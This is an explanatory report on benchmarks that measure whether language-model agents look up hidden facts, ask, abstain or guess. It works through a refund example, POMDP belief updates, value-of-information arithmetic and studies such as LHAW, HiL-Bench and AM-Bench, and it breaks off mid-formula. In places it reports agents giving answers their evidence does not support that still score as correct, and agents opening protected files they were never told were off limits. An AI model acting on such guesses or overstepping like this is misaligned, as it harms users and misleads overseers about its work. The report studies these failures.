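# How benchmarks test whether language-model agents look for hidden information or act on guesses

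## Hidden information and the choice between checking and guessing

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works on a task by calling tools. These tools let it query a database, run code, search files or send messages, and they return results as text. The agent often starts without facts that determine what it should do. These facts, which may concern the environment or the user's wishes, are the task's *hidden state*, and having to act while some of them are unseen is called *partial observability*. The agent can look for the missing facts or act on a guess. Researchers build benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a fixed scoring rule) to measure which it does, but this is difficult because guesses are often right.

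### The agent loop and a disputed refund

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent runs. The agent receives a goal in ordinary language and a first observation. The model writes out its reasoning and then an action, such as a tool call. The environment executes the action and returns a new observation. This cycle repeats until the episode ends, when the agent earns a single reward if it reached the goal. The software that runs this loop is the *harness*. The ordered record of messages, tool calls and observations is the *trajectory*.

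Suppose an agent handles billing for a shop. A customer writes that she was charged twice for one order and asks for a refund of the duplicate. Her account shows two recent charges of $49.99, C1 and C2. One is the duplicate, and the other is for a different order that happened to cost the same. Refunding the wrong charge would reverse a genuine payment and leave the duplicate in place. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a similar case in *From Evidence to Action* to distinguish two kinds of tool call. Opening the record of C2 is an information-gathering action, while issuing the refund is a *consequential action*, which changes something outside the conversation.

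The agent can respond to its ignorance in four ways:

- **Search.** It opens both records and compares the order numbers.
- **Ask.** It writes to the customer, or to someone in the billing department.
- **Abstain.** It withholds the refund and explains why.
- **Guess.** It refunds C2 because, say, the later charge is usually the duplicate.

A guess here means any action that depends on a fact the agent has not established, even if the guess turns out to be right.

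Searching helps only if the missing fact is recorded somewhere. Order numbers are in the database, so a search will find them. A person's preferences may not be written down anywhere, so an agent can't always find them by searching. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the example of a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the budget, the departure time and the tolerance for layovers.

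Abstaining is right when the agent cannot find the fact it needs, or when the facts turn out to rule out the action. But it is not a safe default, because an agent that declined every unclear refund would be useless, even though it would never refund the wrong charge. Lin, Cao and colleagues therefore require "investigated non-action", in which the agent holds back only after checking has established why it should.

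### States, observations and beliefs

The standard mathematical treatment of this predicament is older than language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, start from a robot in an office building where many corridors look the same. They model its situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and that the earlier past makes no further difference. A POMDP has six parts:

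| Part | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| States | The ways the world might be | C1 is the duplicate, or C2 is |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Open a record, write to the customer, refund C1, refund C2, stop |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the state and the action | Opening a record changes nothing; a refund moves money |
| Rewards | The payoff of each action in each state | High for the right refund, negative for the wrong one |
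| Observations | What the agent can perceive | The text of a record, the customer's reply |
| Observation function | The probability of each observation, given the action and the resulting state | How reliably a record or reply picks out the duplicate |

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test, an agent serves customers of a retailer or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) models this test as a POMDP. The hidden state consists of a snapshot of the database and the customer's own context (identity, preferences and how far the conversation has got). The agent acts by calling tools on the database or sending messages to the customer. The database tools respond deterministically, but the simulated customer's next message is partly random and may reveal a little more of what the customer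 wants.

Since the agent cannot see the state, it has to work from a *belief state*, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. Why not simply keep track of the most probable state? Because then an agent that was 51% sure and an agent that was 99% sure would behave identically, and only one of them has good reason to ask for directions. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, the agent revises its old belief *b* into a new one, *b′*, by Bayes' rule:

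b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the transition probabilities T to the old belief to account for the action's effects. The factor O then weights each possible state s′ by how likely it was to produce the observation. The division makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the billing agent is 70% confident that C2 is the duplicate, and that a search of the payment log identifies the duplicate correctly nine times in ten. Searching doesn't change the database, so the sum equals the old belief. If the search identifies C2, the probability that C2 is the duplicate rises to (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66, or about 95%. If the search identifies C1, that probability falls to (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.34, or about 21%.

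An agent's belief can change even when it observes nothing notable. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares, the third of which is a goal the robot can recognise. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the other three. It moves east twice, with each move succeeding nine times in ten, and doesn't see the goal either time. The probability that it is in the easternmost square rises from one third to 0.736. A correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the present state, so an agent that had one could discard the history.

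Language-model agents do not usually compute a belief state. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) include one in their formal account of the agent loop in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, defining it as the agent's internal understanding of its environment, updated after each observation. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) object in *Belief-State Engine* that a deployed agent carries forward only a growing text log. Two logs that justify the same probabilities can lead the model to different actions because their wording differs. The objection seems right, so this report treats a belief state as something a tester can compute from what the agent has seen and compare with what the agent does, not as a description of what happens inside the model.

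Benchmarks distinguish acting from gathering information, whereas Kaelbling and colleagues draw no such line in the POMDP, because in general every action does some of both. Stopping to ask a question delays a robot, and driving into a wall shows it that the corridor is a dead end. The distinction is a reasonable simplification for databases, since reading a record doesn't change it, but a refund attempt that returns an error message also gives the agent information.

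### What a check is worth

Checking before acting is worthwhile when the benefit of the information outweighs the drawbacks of getting it. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" gave the classic way to measure that benefit. The value of a piece of information is the expected payoff of the best decision after learning it, minus the expected payoff of the best decision available now. Dong and colleagues apply this to agents that can question a user. The agent works out the value of each possible question, subtracts a penalty for asking it, and asks the best one only if the difference is positive.

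In this example, a correct refund is worth 10, a wrong one −20, and abstaining 0. Opening the records subtracts 1 and asking a person subtracts 3. For now, both identify the correct charge with certainty. If the agent's confidence in its favoured charge is *p*, the expected value of guessing is 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20, which is 1 at 70% confidence. Opening the records first yields 10 − 1 = 9, and asking yields 10 − 3 = 7, so opening the records leaves the agent 8 better off than guessing.

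| Confidence | Guess | Look up | Ask | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

A lookup beats guessing when 9 > 30p − 20, so when p is below 29/30, or about 97%. Asking beats guessing when 7 > 30p − 20, so when p is below 90%. In general, if an agent would otherwise guess, a decisive check is worth making when the chance of error, multiplied by the gap between a right and a wrong outcome (30 here), exceeds the amount the check deducts from the payoff. If neither check is available, the agent should guess above two-thirds confidence and abstain below it.

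If the cost of a wrong refund rises from 20 to 200, the lookup is worthwhile at any confidence up to 99.5%, even though the agent's evidence is the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* with a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably ship routine printed documents to it unchecked, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. A fixed rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 90%" is therefore correct for only one combination of stakes and checking costs. Dong and colleagues found that such thresholds needed retuning for each task and each cost of asking. Their own method, which estimates the value of each question, matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions in tests with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

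Real checks can also be wrong, like the payment log that is right nine times in ten. If an agent that is 70% confident follows the log, it refunds the right charge 90% of the time, which is worth 7, or 6 after subtracting 1 for the search. Asking a person who certainly knows is now the better choice, at 7, even though the penalty for asking is three times as large. If the agent is 95% confident in C2 and the log contradicts it, its confidence falls to about 68%, and refunding C2 is still barely the best choice. The agent would refund C2 whatever the log showed, so the search has no value and only subtracts 1. Wang and colleagues, following Howard, take as their basic principle that a check has value only if some result of it would change what the agent does next.

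The same reasoning can favour giving up without looking. If the agent again starts out 70% confident, a confirming log entry raises its confidence to 95%. But if a wrong refund costs more than 210, even 95% is too low to justify going ahead, so an agent with no better check should abstain without looking at the log. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, as the stakes rise, the best response to the same piece of information can change from "act" to "verify" to "decline without verifying".

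### Some guesses are rational

An agent that acts without checking has therefore not necessarily made a mistake. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of someone who is fairly sure of a lock's combination and might sensibly try it before looking it up. In their best-known example, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger (a penalty of 100) and the other a reward of 10. It can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. With no limit on the number of steps, the optimal policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the opposite door. By Bayes' rule, the agent is then about 97% sure. An agent following this policy will still open the tiger's door about 3% of the time, and it would be wrong to mark it down for that.

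A benchmark that fails every unverified action rests on the assumption that checking was worthwhile. This is often a fair assumption, since reading a billing record takes one tool call and a wrong refund can be expensive, but the test's designer has to establish it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests models on tasks where the penalty for checking is explicit. In the simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize, and each inspection multiplies the final reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The optimal rule is to commit to a box once its probability of holding the prize exceeds the discount factor. If each inspection reduces the reward by a fifth, for instance, the agent should open any box it considers more than 80% likely to hold the prize. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the optimal policy in 23% of puzzles when it did not have the boxes' probabilities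 and in 94% when the prompt supplied them. No agent can follow the rule reliably without the probabilities, so the 23% is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. The 94% shows that a small model can decide well between checking and committing once it has the probabilities, at least with step-by-step reasoning switched on. With reasoning off, it followed the policy in only 20% of puzzles with the probabilities and 11% without them.

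Ding and colleagues also found that agents sometimes checked too much. On factual questions with an optional document search, Qwen3-8B searched 97.7% of the time and answered 62% correctly with reasoning off, compared with 61% and 50% with reasoning on. But each search took away at least 35% of the reward, so the model earned a lower average reward with reasoning off (0.244) than with reasoning on (0.283). If the penalty had been small, it would have earned more with reasoning off. In a separate file-reading task, the same model always ran a test before its first attempt at the real code, regardless of how the penalties for the two compared, and it still did so after reinforcement learning on the task.

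### Why the final result is not enough

Even when the billing agent clearly ought to have opened the records, many tests would not show whether it did. In τ-bench, an episode scores 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this final-state evaluation and points out that it reduces everything to a single yes-or-no check and does not assess the path the agent took. Its advantages are that it is fast, needs no human judge, and lets agents reach the goal by different routes.

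One agent might handle the refund by opening both records, comparing the order numbers and refunding C2. Another might guess and refund C2 immediately. The two databases are identical at the end, so both agents get the same score. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that a score of 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a successful episode, since an agent might process a return without the explicit confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

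Averaging over many tasks does not remove the problem. If the guesser is right 70% of the time, over a hundred refunds it scores 70% and the agent that looks things up scores 100%. Using the values above, the guesser's refunds are worth 100 in total and the other agent's are worth 900. Repeating a task exposes some lucky guessers, but not a model that makes the same lucky guess every time.

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, isolated the effect in a small experiment. The model saw a table of five candidates and had to report whether exactly one of them qualified. One field that could change the answer was labeled NOT_SUPPLIED, which the instructions defined as unknown, not false. A single tool call would have revealed the value. Bronder gave each visible table two hidden versions of the facts, which the model could not tell apart without the tool call. Exactly one candidate qualified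 in only one of the versions, so an answer given without the call was right for one version and wrong for the other.

In 64 such cases, Qwen3-32B, running on a local machine, gave 21 answers that its evidence did not support. Eleven were correct and ten were wrong, a nearly even split, as expected when the model cannot distinguish the two versions. The model scores 54 out of 64 when marked on the answer alone, but 43 when marked on whether the evidence supported the answer. The tasks are artificial, and the failure is far from universal. In a larger run of 512 responses, Qwen3-32B made the mistake 33 times, while Gemma 4, under the same sampling settings, called the tool every time and never made it.

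The obvious remedy is to score how the agent reached its result as well as the result itself. *GroundEval* (2026) calls a right answer "state-invalid correct" if it rests on evidence the agent was not entitled to use or on a search it never made. In one of its examples, an agent reports that no postmortem (a written review of an incident) exists without having searched the place where the company keeps them. For the refund, Lin, Cao and colleagues count the action as supported only if every required fact about C2 was established beforehand, so reading C1's matching amount does not qualify. *ROAM-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that explore physical scenes, scores the result separately from the required observations and interactions, and its strict measure of success demands both. Separate scores also show when an agent looks at everything it should but still answers wrongly. Lin, Cao and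 colleagues acknowledge that even a complete trajectory records what information the agent had when it acted but does not establish whether the model relied on it.

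## How test tasks hide information and confirm that it is needed

A benchmark designer who wants to know whether an agent looks before it acts has to hide a fact, and then has to show that the agent could not do without it. What a careful agent should do depends on where the fact is, as four versions of the refund case illustrate:

| Where the fact is | Example | What a careful agent does |
|---|---|---|
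| In the environment | The order numbers are in the charge records | Searches |
| In a person's head | The customer would prefer store credit but hasn't said so | Asks |
| In a tool's behaviour | The refund tool takes amounts in cents, and its documentation omits this | Tries the tool where a mistake does no harm |
| Nowhere | Someone deleted the charge records, and the customer can't remember | Abstains |

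Benchmarks such as AgentAbstain use paired tasks to check whether agents abstain when they should. To test whether agents look for a fact, the designer has to leave it out of what the agent is first shown but give the agent a way to find it.

### Facts in a searchable store

Some tests spread the hidden facts over a grid map that the agent uncovers as it moves. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts them in documents instead. It splits each problem in GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems, into its question and its premises. The agent sees only the question, such as how much Alice spent in total, and has to find the premises in a database.

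Splitting the problems creates a new ambiguity. If Alice spends 5 dollars on ice cream in one problem and 20 dollars on a book in another, a question about how much she spent has no definite answer once both purchases are in the same database. Zhu and colleagues therefore assign a different month and year to each problem that shares a character's name, and they invent names for unnamed characters. Language models then write a document around each premise and check that no document reveals another premise. In 30% of the documents, the character's name appears only in a label that the agent sees after retrieving the document, so searching for "Alice" doesn't find every document about her. The full set has 7,323 problems and 32,315 documents. Each search returns five documents, and the agent can page through up to 100.

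Since the arithmetic is easy, most of the difficulty lies in finding the premises. GPT-5 answered 67% of a sample of 100 tasks correctly, about 33 points lower than when it had the documents in its prompt. DeepSeek-V3 answered 19% correctly, about 80 points lower than with the documents. Models that returned more often to topics they had searched earlier tended to score higher, but pressing three open models to keep searching barely helped.

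Zhu and colleagues kept a problem only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve it from its documents. This filter shows that the documents are sufficient, but not that every one is necessary, and the results suggest that some are not. OpenAI's o3 was right on 68% of tasks but found all the relevant documents on only 53%, so it answered at least 15% of tasks correctly without the full evidence. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 19% and found all the relevant documents on 8%. Some premises may be easy to guess or irrelevant to the calculation, and a model may remember problems that have been public since 2021.

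### Facts about what a tool does

An agent can have every record it needs and still not know how its tools behave. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, distinguish two reasons for this. A tool may be simple to describe but have missing or inaccurate documentation. Or it may be too complicated for anyone to describe fully, like a search engine whose makers can't predict how it will rank every result. Their benchmark has three environments:

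- **Function calling.** The agent gets a simple request, such as finding the current weather, and a few functions with meaningless names and no descriptions. The names change from problem to problem, so it can't carry over what it learned. Easier versions restore either the descriptions or the names of the parameters (the inputs a function expects).
- **Chess.** The agent doesn't choose moves itself. On each turn it picks one of several engines that look identical from outside but differ in playing strength, or in the phase of the game they are good at.
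- **Search.** The agent answers obscure questions using anonymous search tools, each of which covers a different subject area.

Hallinan and colleagues also ran the agents with accurate documentation to see how much the hidden information matters. When the chess engines differed in strength, GPT-5 picked the strongest one every time with accurate descriptions and only 25% of the time without them. In the search environment with only subject-specific tools, accurate descriptions raised GPT-5's accuracy from 18.1% to 22.5%. Most failures in that environment would have happened even with accurate descriptions, so they are poor evidence that an agent missed something about its tools.

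The agent can uncover this kind of fact by experiment. In a method called ToolObserver, an agent attempts the task, a second model reads the record of the attempt and rewrites the tool descriptions, and the cycle repeats. On the function-calling tasks with descriptions but no parameter information, OpenAI's models at first scored zero because they kept calling the functions with no inputs. ToolObserver raised the score to 0.86, against 0.95 with accurate documentation. GPT-5's choice among chess engines of different strengths improved only from 25% to 29%, although the agent won more games. Such experiments suit a chess engine or a weather service, but a billing agent can't responsibly run an undocumented refund function on a customer's account to find out what it does.

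### Facts removed from the instructions

The simplest way to make a fact known only to a person is to remove it from a complete set of instructions. This creates *underspecification*, which means that the instructions no longer contain everything the agent needs to do the task as intended. *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), by Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, turns this into a procedure that works on existing benchmarks. It uses tasks from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for repairs to real software; and MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many different tools. The chosen tasks were ones on which agents did reasonably well with complete instructions, so that a later failure would point to the missing detail.

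A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first reads the instructions and marks the pieces of information that could come out. It sorts them into four categories:

- **Goal:** what to produce, such as a file with particular columns.
- **Constraint:** the rules to follow, such as a spending limit or a date range.
- **Input:** where the material is, such as the name of a data file.
- **Context:** background knowledge, such as what a company means by "overtime".

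It then gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. *Criticality* is how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value, and *guessability* is how easily the agent could recover the right one. They combine into a ranking:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A detail's priority is its criticality × (1 − its guessability). If the task fails unless the output file has a certain name, and nothing else reveals that name, the priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally critical input file that the agent might find by listing a folder gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and an obvious default gets 0. The formula roughly follows the rule for when a check is worth making, with criticality standing for how serious an error would be and 1 − guessability for its probability.

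The next step is to remove one or more of the high-priority pieces. Pu and colleagues show three ways to do this, using a request that gives an exact colour code for making a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue. The first deletes the colour and leaves an instruction to change the background colour. The second replaces the colour with a vague phrase, "a specific shade of blue", and the third with a generic one, "an appropriate color".

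A detail can look critical on paper and still be easy to work out. In another of their examples, the original task is to calculate each employee's total earnings and to create a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The variant drops the calculation, but the column heading still indicates what to calculate. The final step is therefore to run agents on each variant, usually three times, and record which of the task's checkpoints each run passed. This pattern of passes and failures is the run's terminal state. The runs put the variant in one of four classes:

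| Class | What happened in the trials |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeded, but the terminal states differed |
| Benign | Every run succeeded with the same terminal state |
| New task | Every run failed in the same way, but did what the altered instructions asked |

Pu and colleagues generated 233 candidate variants by deleting information from 13 TheAgentCompany tasks. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. They discarded the new tasks and sampled from the rest. The published set, which also includes variants from the other two benchmarks, has 285: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The benign variants show whether an agent asks for details it could have worked out. Pu and colleagues chose the proportions, which therefore do not indicate how often a missing detail makes a task fail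 in practice.

Vague wording caused more failures than deletion. When Pu and colleagues tried all three methods on the TheAgentCompany tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of the variants made by deletion, 27.5% of the generic ones and 19.2% of the vague ones. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" seems to refer to something definite, so the agent picks a candidate and carries on, whereas it may notice when the information is missing altogether. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and 13 original tasks.

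A larger experiment suggests the opposite. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents each of 48 tasks in seven versions, one with complete instructions and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Average success was 76.5% with complete instructions. It fell to 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when the goal was missing, and to 27.8% when the context was ambiguous and 19.4% when the context was missing.

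Part of the disagreement comes from how AM-Bench scores questions. Nobody answers them, so a run that stops to ask usually counts as a failure, even if asking was sensible. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that asked with the same system's average on the complete task. Success with a missing goal then rose to 36.6%, above the 31.6% for an ambiguous one. Missing context still lowered success more than ambiguous context did. Whether missing or ambiguous information is worse therefore seems to depend on what is missing and on whether anyone is available to answer.

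### Blockers that appear only during the work

LHAW removes information only from the opening instructions, so an attentive reader might notice the gap immediately. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), also from Scale AI, designed the tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* so that the agent comes across most gaps only after it has started. Half of the 300 tasks are software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are questions from the BIRD collection that the agent answers by querying a database. Human annotators altered the instructions and the accompanying material, including program code, descriptions of database tables and notes on business rules. They planted 1,131 *blockers*, three to five in each task. A blocker is a gap that prevents the agent from completing the task correctly until someone resolves it.

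About 42% of the blockers are cases of missing information. A question might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" when nothing specifies how short a stop must be to count as quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern Californian schools that names schools in southern California. The answers are in a separate registry. A tool called ask_human releases the answer for a blocker only if the agent's question targets that blocker.

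Each blocker has to meet seven criteria. To be believable, it must be realistic and fit the existing task, so annotators can't invent an outlandish requirement or leave a visible placeholder. To be necessary, it must be critical, its answer must appear nowhere the agent can look, and there must be too many possible answers to guess or try in turn. For example, annotators can't hide the number of retries if the answer is 3, because experienced programmers would assume that. To make scoring possible, the blocker must have one exact answer (objectivity), and resolving it must not reveal the answer to another blocker (independence).

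Trinh and colleagues then ran two checks on every task. The reference models could pass no more than 5% of the time without the ask_human tool, and at least one model had to come close to 90% with all the answers supplied. The first check suggests that agents can't get around the blockers, and the second suggests that the blockers are the main obstacle. People also reviewed each task five or six times. To guard against lucky passes, the annotators compress the software project's history so that an agent can't look up the original text, and they reject any database question whose correct answer is an empty table, since a wrong query that returned nothing would also count as correct.

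The second check is less reassuring for the software tasks than for the database tasks. With every answer supplied, the four models in the main experiment solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. On the software tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 85%, but Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex solved only 67% to 69%, so about a third of these tasks were too hard for those three models even with nothing hidden.

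To test whether the blockers emerge during the work, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the ask_human tool but no means of inspecting the database. The share of blockers it asked about, called *blocker recall*, fell from 61% to 11%. The fall was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. The experiment covered only one model and only the database tasks, but the difference is large. An agent with a low recall score may therefore have failed to ask because it prefers to guess, or because it never opened the table where the problem would have become apparent.

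### How long a fact stays necessary

These checks count information as needed when particular models failed to work it out, so the label can be wrong for another model tested at the same time. On the SWE-Bench Pro variants that Pu and colleagues classed as outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them in at least one of three attempts, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. GPT-5.2 also solved every divergent and every benign variant in the set, as would be expected if its own trials had determined the labels. The labels were more reliable on MCP-Atlas, where no model solved more than 14% of the outcome-critical variants without help.

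Chance also affects the labels. If an agent can work out a missing detail 30% of the time, it will still fail three times in a row with probability 0.7³, so about 34% of such variants would be classed as outcome-critical. More trials would reduce this error, but they are expensive to run on long tasks.

HiL-Bench is better protected, because even a more intelligent model can't work out an arbitrary number that exists only in the registry. But its 5% limit applies to whole tasks, and passing a task requires resolving every blocker in it. If a task has four blockers and an agent guesses each one correctly 47% of the time, independently of the others, it passes only about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). A task can therefore meet the limit even if each of its blockers is fairly easy to guess. The automatic check can't catch such blockers, though the human reviewers are supposed to. The ambiguous requests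 seem most at risk, since a model with a better sense of what people usually mean will pick the intended reading more often.

On Scale Labs' December 2026 leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the newer models Muse Wonder 1.0 and Claude Fable 5.2 score 79.7% and 77.3% with the ask_human tool available, while GPT-5.4 scores 9.7%. The leaderboard covers only runs with the tool, so it doesn't show whether the improvement comes from better questions, better guesses, better programming or a mixture. Running the new models without the tool would separate the effect of guessing from that of asking and show whether the 5% limit still holds.

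### When the altered task is a different task

Removing a detail sometimes leaves a request that is complete but different. In an example from Pu and colleagues, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". An agent that returns everyone has done what the user asked and should not be faulted for not asking about ages. To catch such cases, the researchers have a language model read the final responses from all the trials and mark a variant as a new task if every trial reached the same answer and that answer satisfies the altered instructions.

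A variant is removed only if all the answers agree, so some variants stay in the benchmark even though the agent arguably had no need to ask. Suppose the instructions ask for "an appropriate color" and three runs choose three different colours, none of them the sky blue that the checker accepts. All three fail, though each arguably did what the user wanted, since the instructions let the agent choose. Because the answers differ, the variant is kept and looks like a case in which the agent should have asked.

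AM-Bench has a more extreme version of this problem because it scores every variant against the complete original task. When Huang and colleagues removed the constraints altogether, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but all 20 combinations of model and harness had a success rate of zero. Every run that finished the work had broken a rule the agent had never seen, such as a ban on opening certain protected files. An agent has little reason to ask about a prohibition if nothing hints that one exists. The result is useful to anyone writing instructions because it shows that agents break unstated rules, but it doesn't measure their judgment, since careful and reckless agents get the same score.

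A benchmark can avoid much of this by hiding information only where the right action remains clear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) uses 69 families of tasks based on incidents in operating software systems. Within each family, the environment and the correct safe action stay the same, but the instructions vary in how clearly they convey the intention, the target and the permitted scope of the action. Any change in behaviour within a family must therefore come from the wording or from chance. The designer still has to show that the safe action is right for even the vaguest version. This is easier when the alternative is deleting the wrong server than when it is choosing the wrong shade of blue.

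### Whether real users leave such gaps

Real requests are often brief, but that doesn't establish that their gaps resemble the artificial ones. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions with AI coding assistants, found that about a third of messages had 50 characters or fewer, and that users often filled in their requirements over several turns. Pu and colleagues, however, derived their four categories from the ways agents failed on office tasks, not from what users tend to leave out. Automatic deletion can also produce wording that no person would write. In the spreadsheet example, removing the words "horizontally centered" left an instruction to make sure that all cell values "are in their cells". An agent could notice from the odd sentence alone that something was missing.

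In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied what real users leave out of their questions. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research assistant, and compared each researcher's first question with the final reformulated one. In 176 pairs, the final question contained information that the first had lacked. Of the first questions in these pairs, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a place, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer; some lacked more than one of these. Wen, Dong and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from other questions.

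They also tested whether the artificial questions could pass for real ones. GPT-4o was asked which of two incomplete questions a person had written and was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o is an old model and a newer one might do better. The test also covers only how natural the questions look, and two questions can look equally natural even if an agent could easily fill the gap in one but not the other.

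The best evidence on that point comes from coding. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) analysed 718 opening requests from real programming sessions. In 88% of them, the user stated the problem and added little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the tasks in two standard benchmarks. *RealSWE* then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests in content and style. Across seven models, the average share of tasks solved was 6.4 percentage points lower on the rewritten versions than on the originals. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%.

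This drop is small compared with the near-total failure that HiL-Bench requires when nobody can help. Both results can be right, because Trinh and colleagues selected gaps that agents could not get past, whereas Kim and colleagues reproduced the usual ones, many of which an agent can fill by reading the code. The small drop may still understate the effect of real gaps, because some RealSWE tasks come from SWE-Bench Verified. Trinh and colleagues avoided that benchmark because leading models have memorised many of its problems, and a model that has memorised a solution hardly needs the instructions. The missing details also differed in importance. For bug fixes, adding a description of how the software should behave raised success by 8 points, whereas adding steps for reproducing the fault or details of the user's system made no measurable difference.

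## Measuring how well agents search their environment

A benchmark can record whether an agent found a missing fact in its environment, but that doesn't show how well the agent searched. One billing agent might open the two relevant charge records and stop. Another might open two hundred records, some of them five times, before it reaches the same two. A third might find the order numbers at once but keep browsing instead of issuing the refund. Researchers describe these behaviours with two terms from reinforcement learning, *exploration* (acting to learn something new) and *exploitation* (acting on what one already knows).

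The earliest tests of this kind were games. In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a room, types commands such as "open drawer", and learns where things are and which key fits which lock. TextWorld, released in 2018, generates such games automatically. That year, Menashe and Stone also published a configurable escape room for testing reinforcement-learning programs. Such games usually score whether the player finished or how many points it collected. A low score can result from a poor search, a forgotten clue or a bad plan, and newer benchmarks try to distinguish these causes.

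### A grid with an unknown task graph

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use only the agent's moves to distinguish the two kinds of error. Their agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. It sees its position, the directions it can move, and the contents of its current cell. At any moment, each cell is either visited, a *frontier cell* (not yet visited but next to a visited cell), or unknown.

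Some cells contain tasks that depend on one another. To make tomato pasta with cheese, for example, the agent must find pasta and sauce, combine them, and then add the cheese. The dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of prerequisites that never loops back on itself. A task may require all of its prerequisites or only one of them. When the agent enters a task's cell, it learns the names of the neighbouring tasks in the graph but not where they are. Entering the cell completes the task if the required prerequisites are done; otherwise the agent has to come back later. The episode ends when the agent completes the goal task or has made three times as many moves as the map has open cells. In the main experiment the tasks have random names such as 9J7T, so the agent can't guess the order from the names.

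A task is *pending* if the agent knows where it is and has completed its prerequisites, but has not yet gone back to complete it. What the agent should do next depends on which tasks are pending and whether any frontier cells remain:

| Case | Situation | Useful destinations | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No task is pending | Frontier cells | Explore |
| 2 | The goal is pending | The goal's cell | Exploit |
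| 3 | Other tasks are pending, and no frontier cells remain | Cells of pending tasks | Exploit |
| 4 | Other tasks are pending, and frontier cells remain | Both kinds of cell | Either |

In Case 4, Park and colleagues penalise neither going directly back to a pending task nor taking a detour to explore, because the better choice depends on parts of the map that the agent hasn't seen. For example, the direct route might take five moves through familiar cells, while a detour of seven moves would reveal five new ones.

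### Which moves count as errors

A move is a *gain* if it enters a useful destination or brings the agent closer to at least one. Any other move is an error. This rule detects an agent that walks away from its only destination, but not one that goes back and forth between two. If there is a frontier cell at each end of a corridor, every step brings the agent closer to one of them, so it could pace the corridor forever without making an error.

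Park and colleagues therefore also keep track of the *no-progress trajectory*: all the moves since the agent last entered a frontier cell or completed a pending task. From these moves they compute a *stale score*:

S = c + e + n

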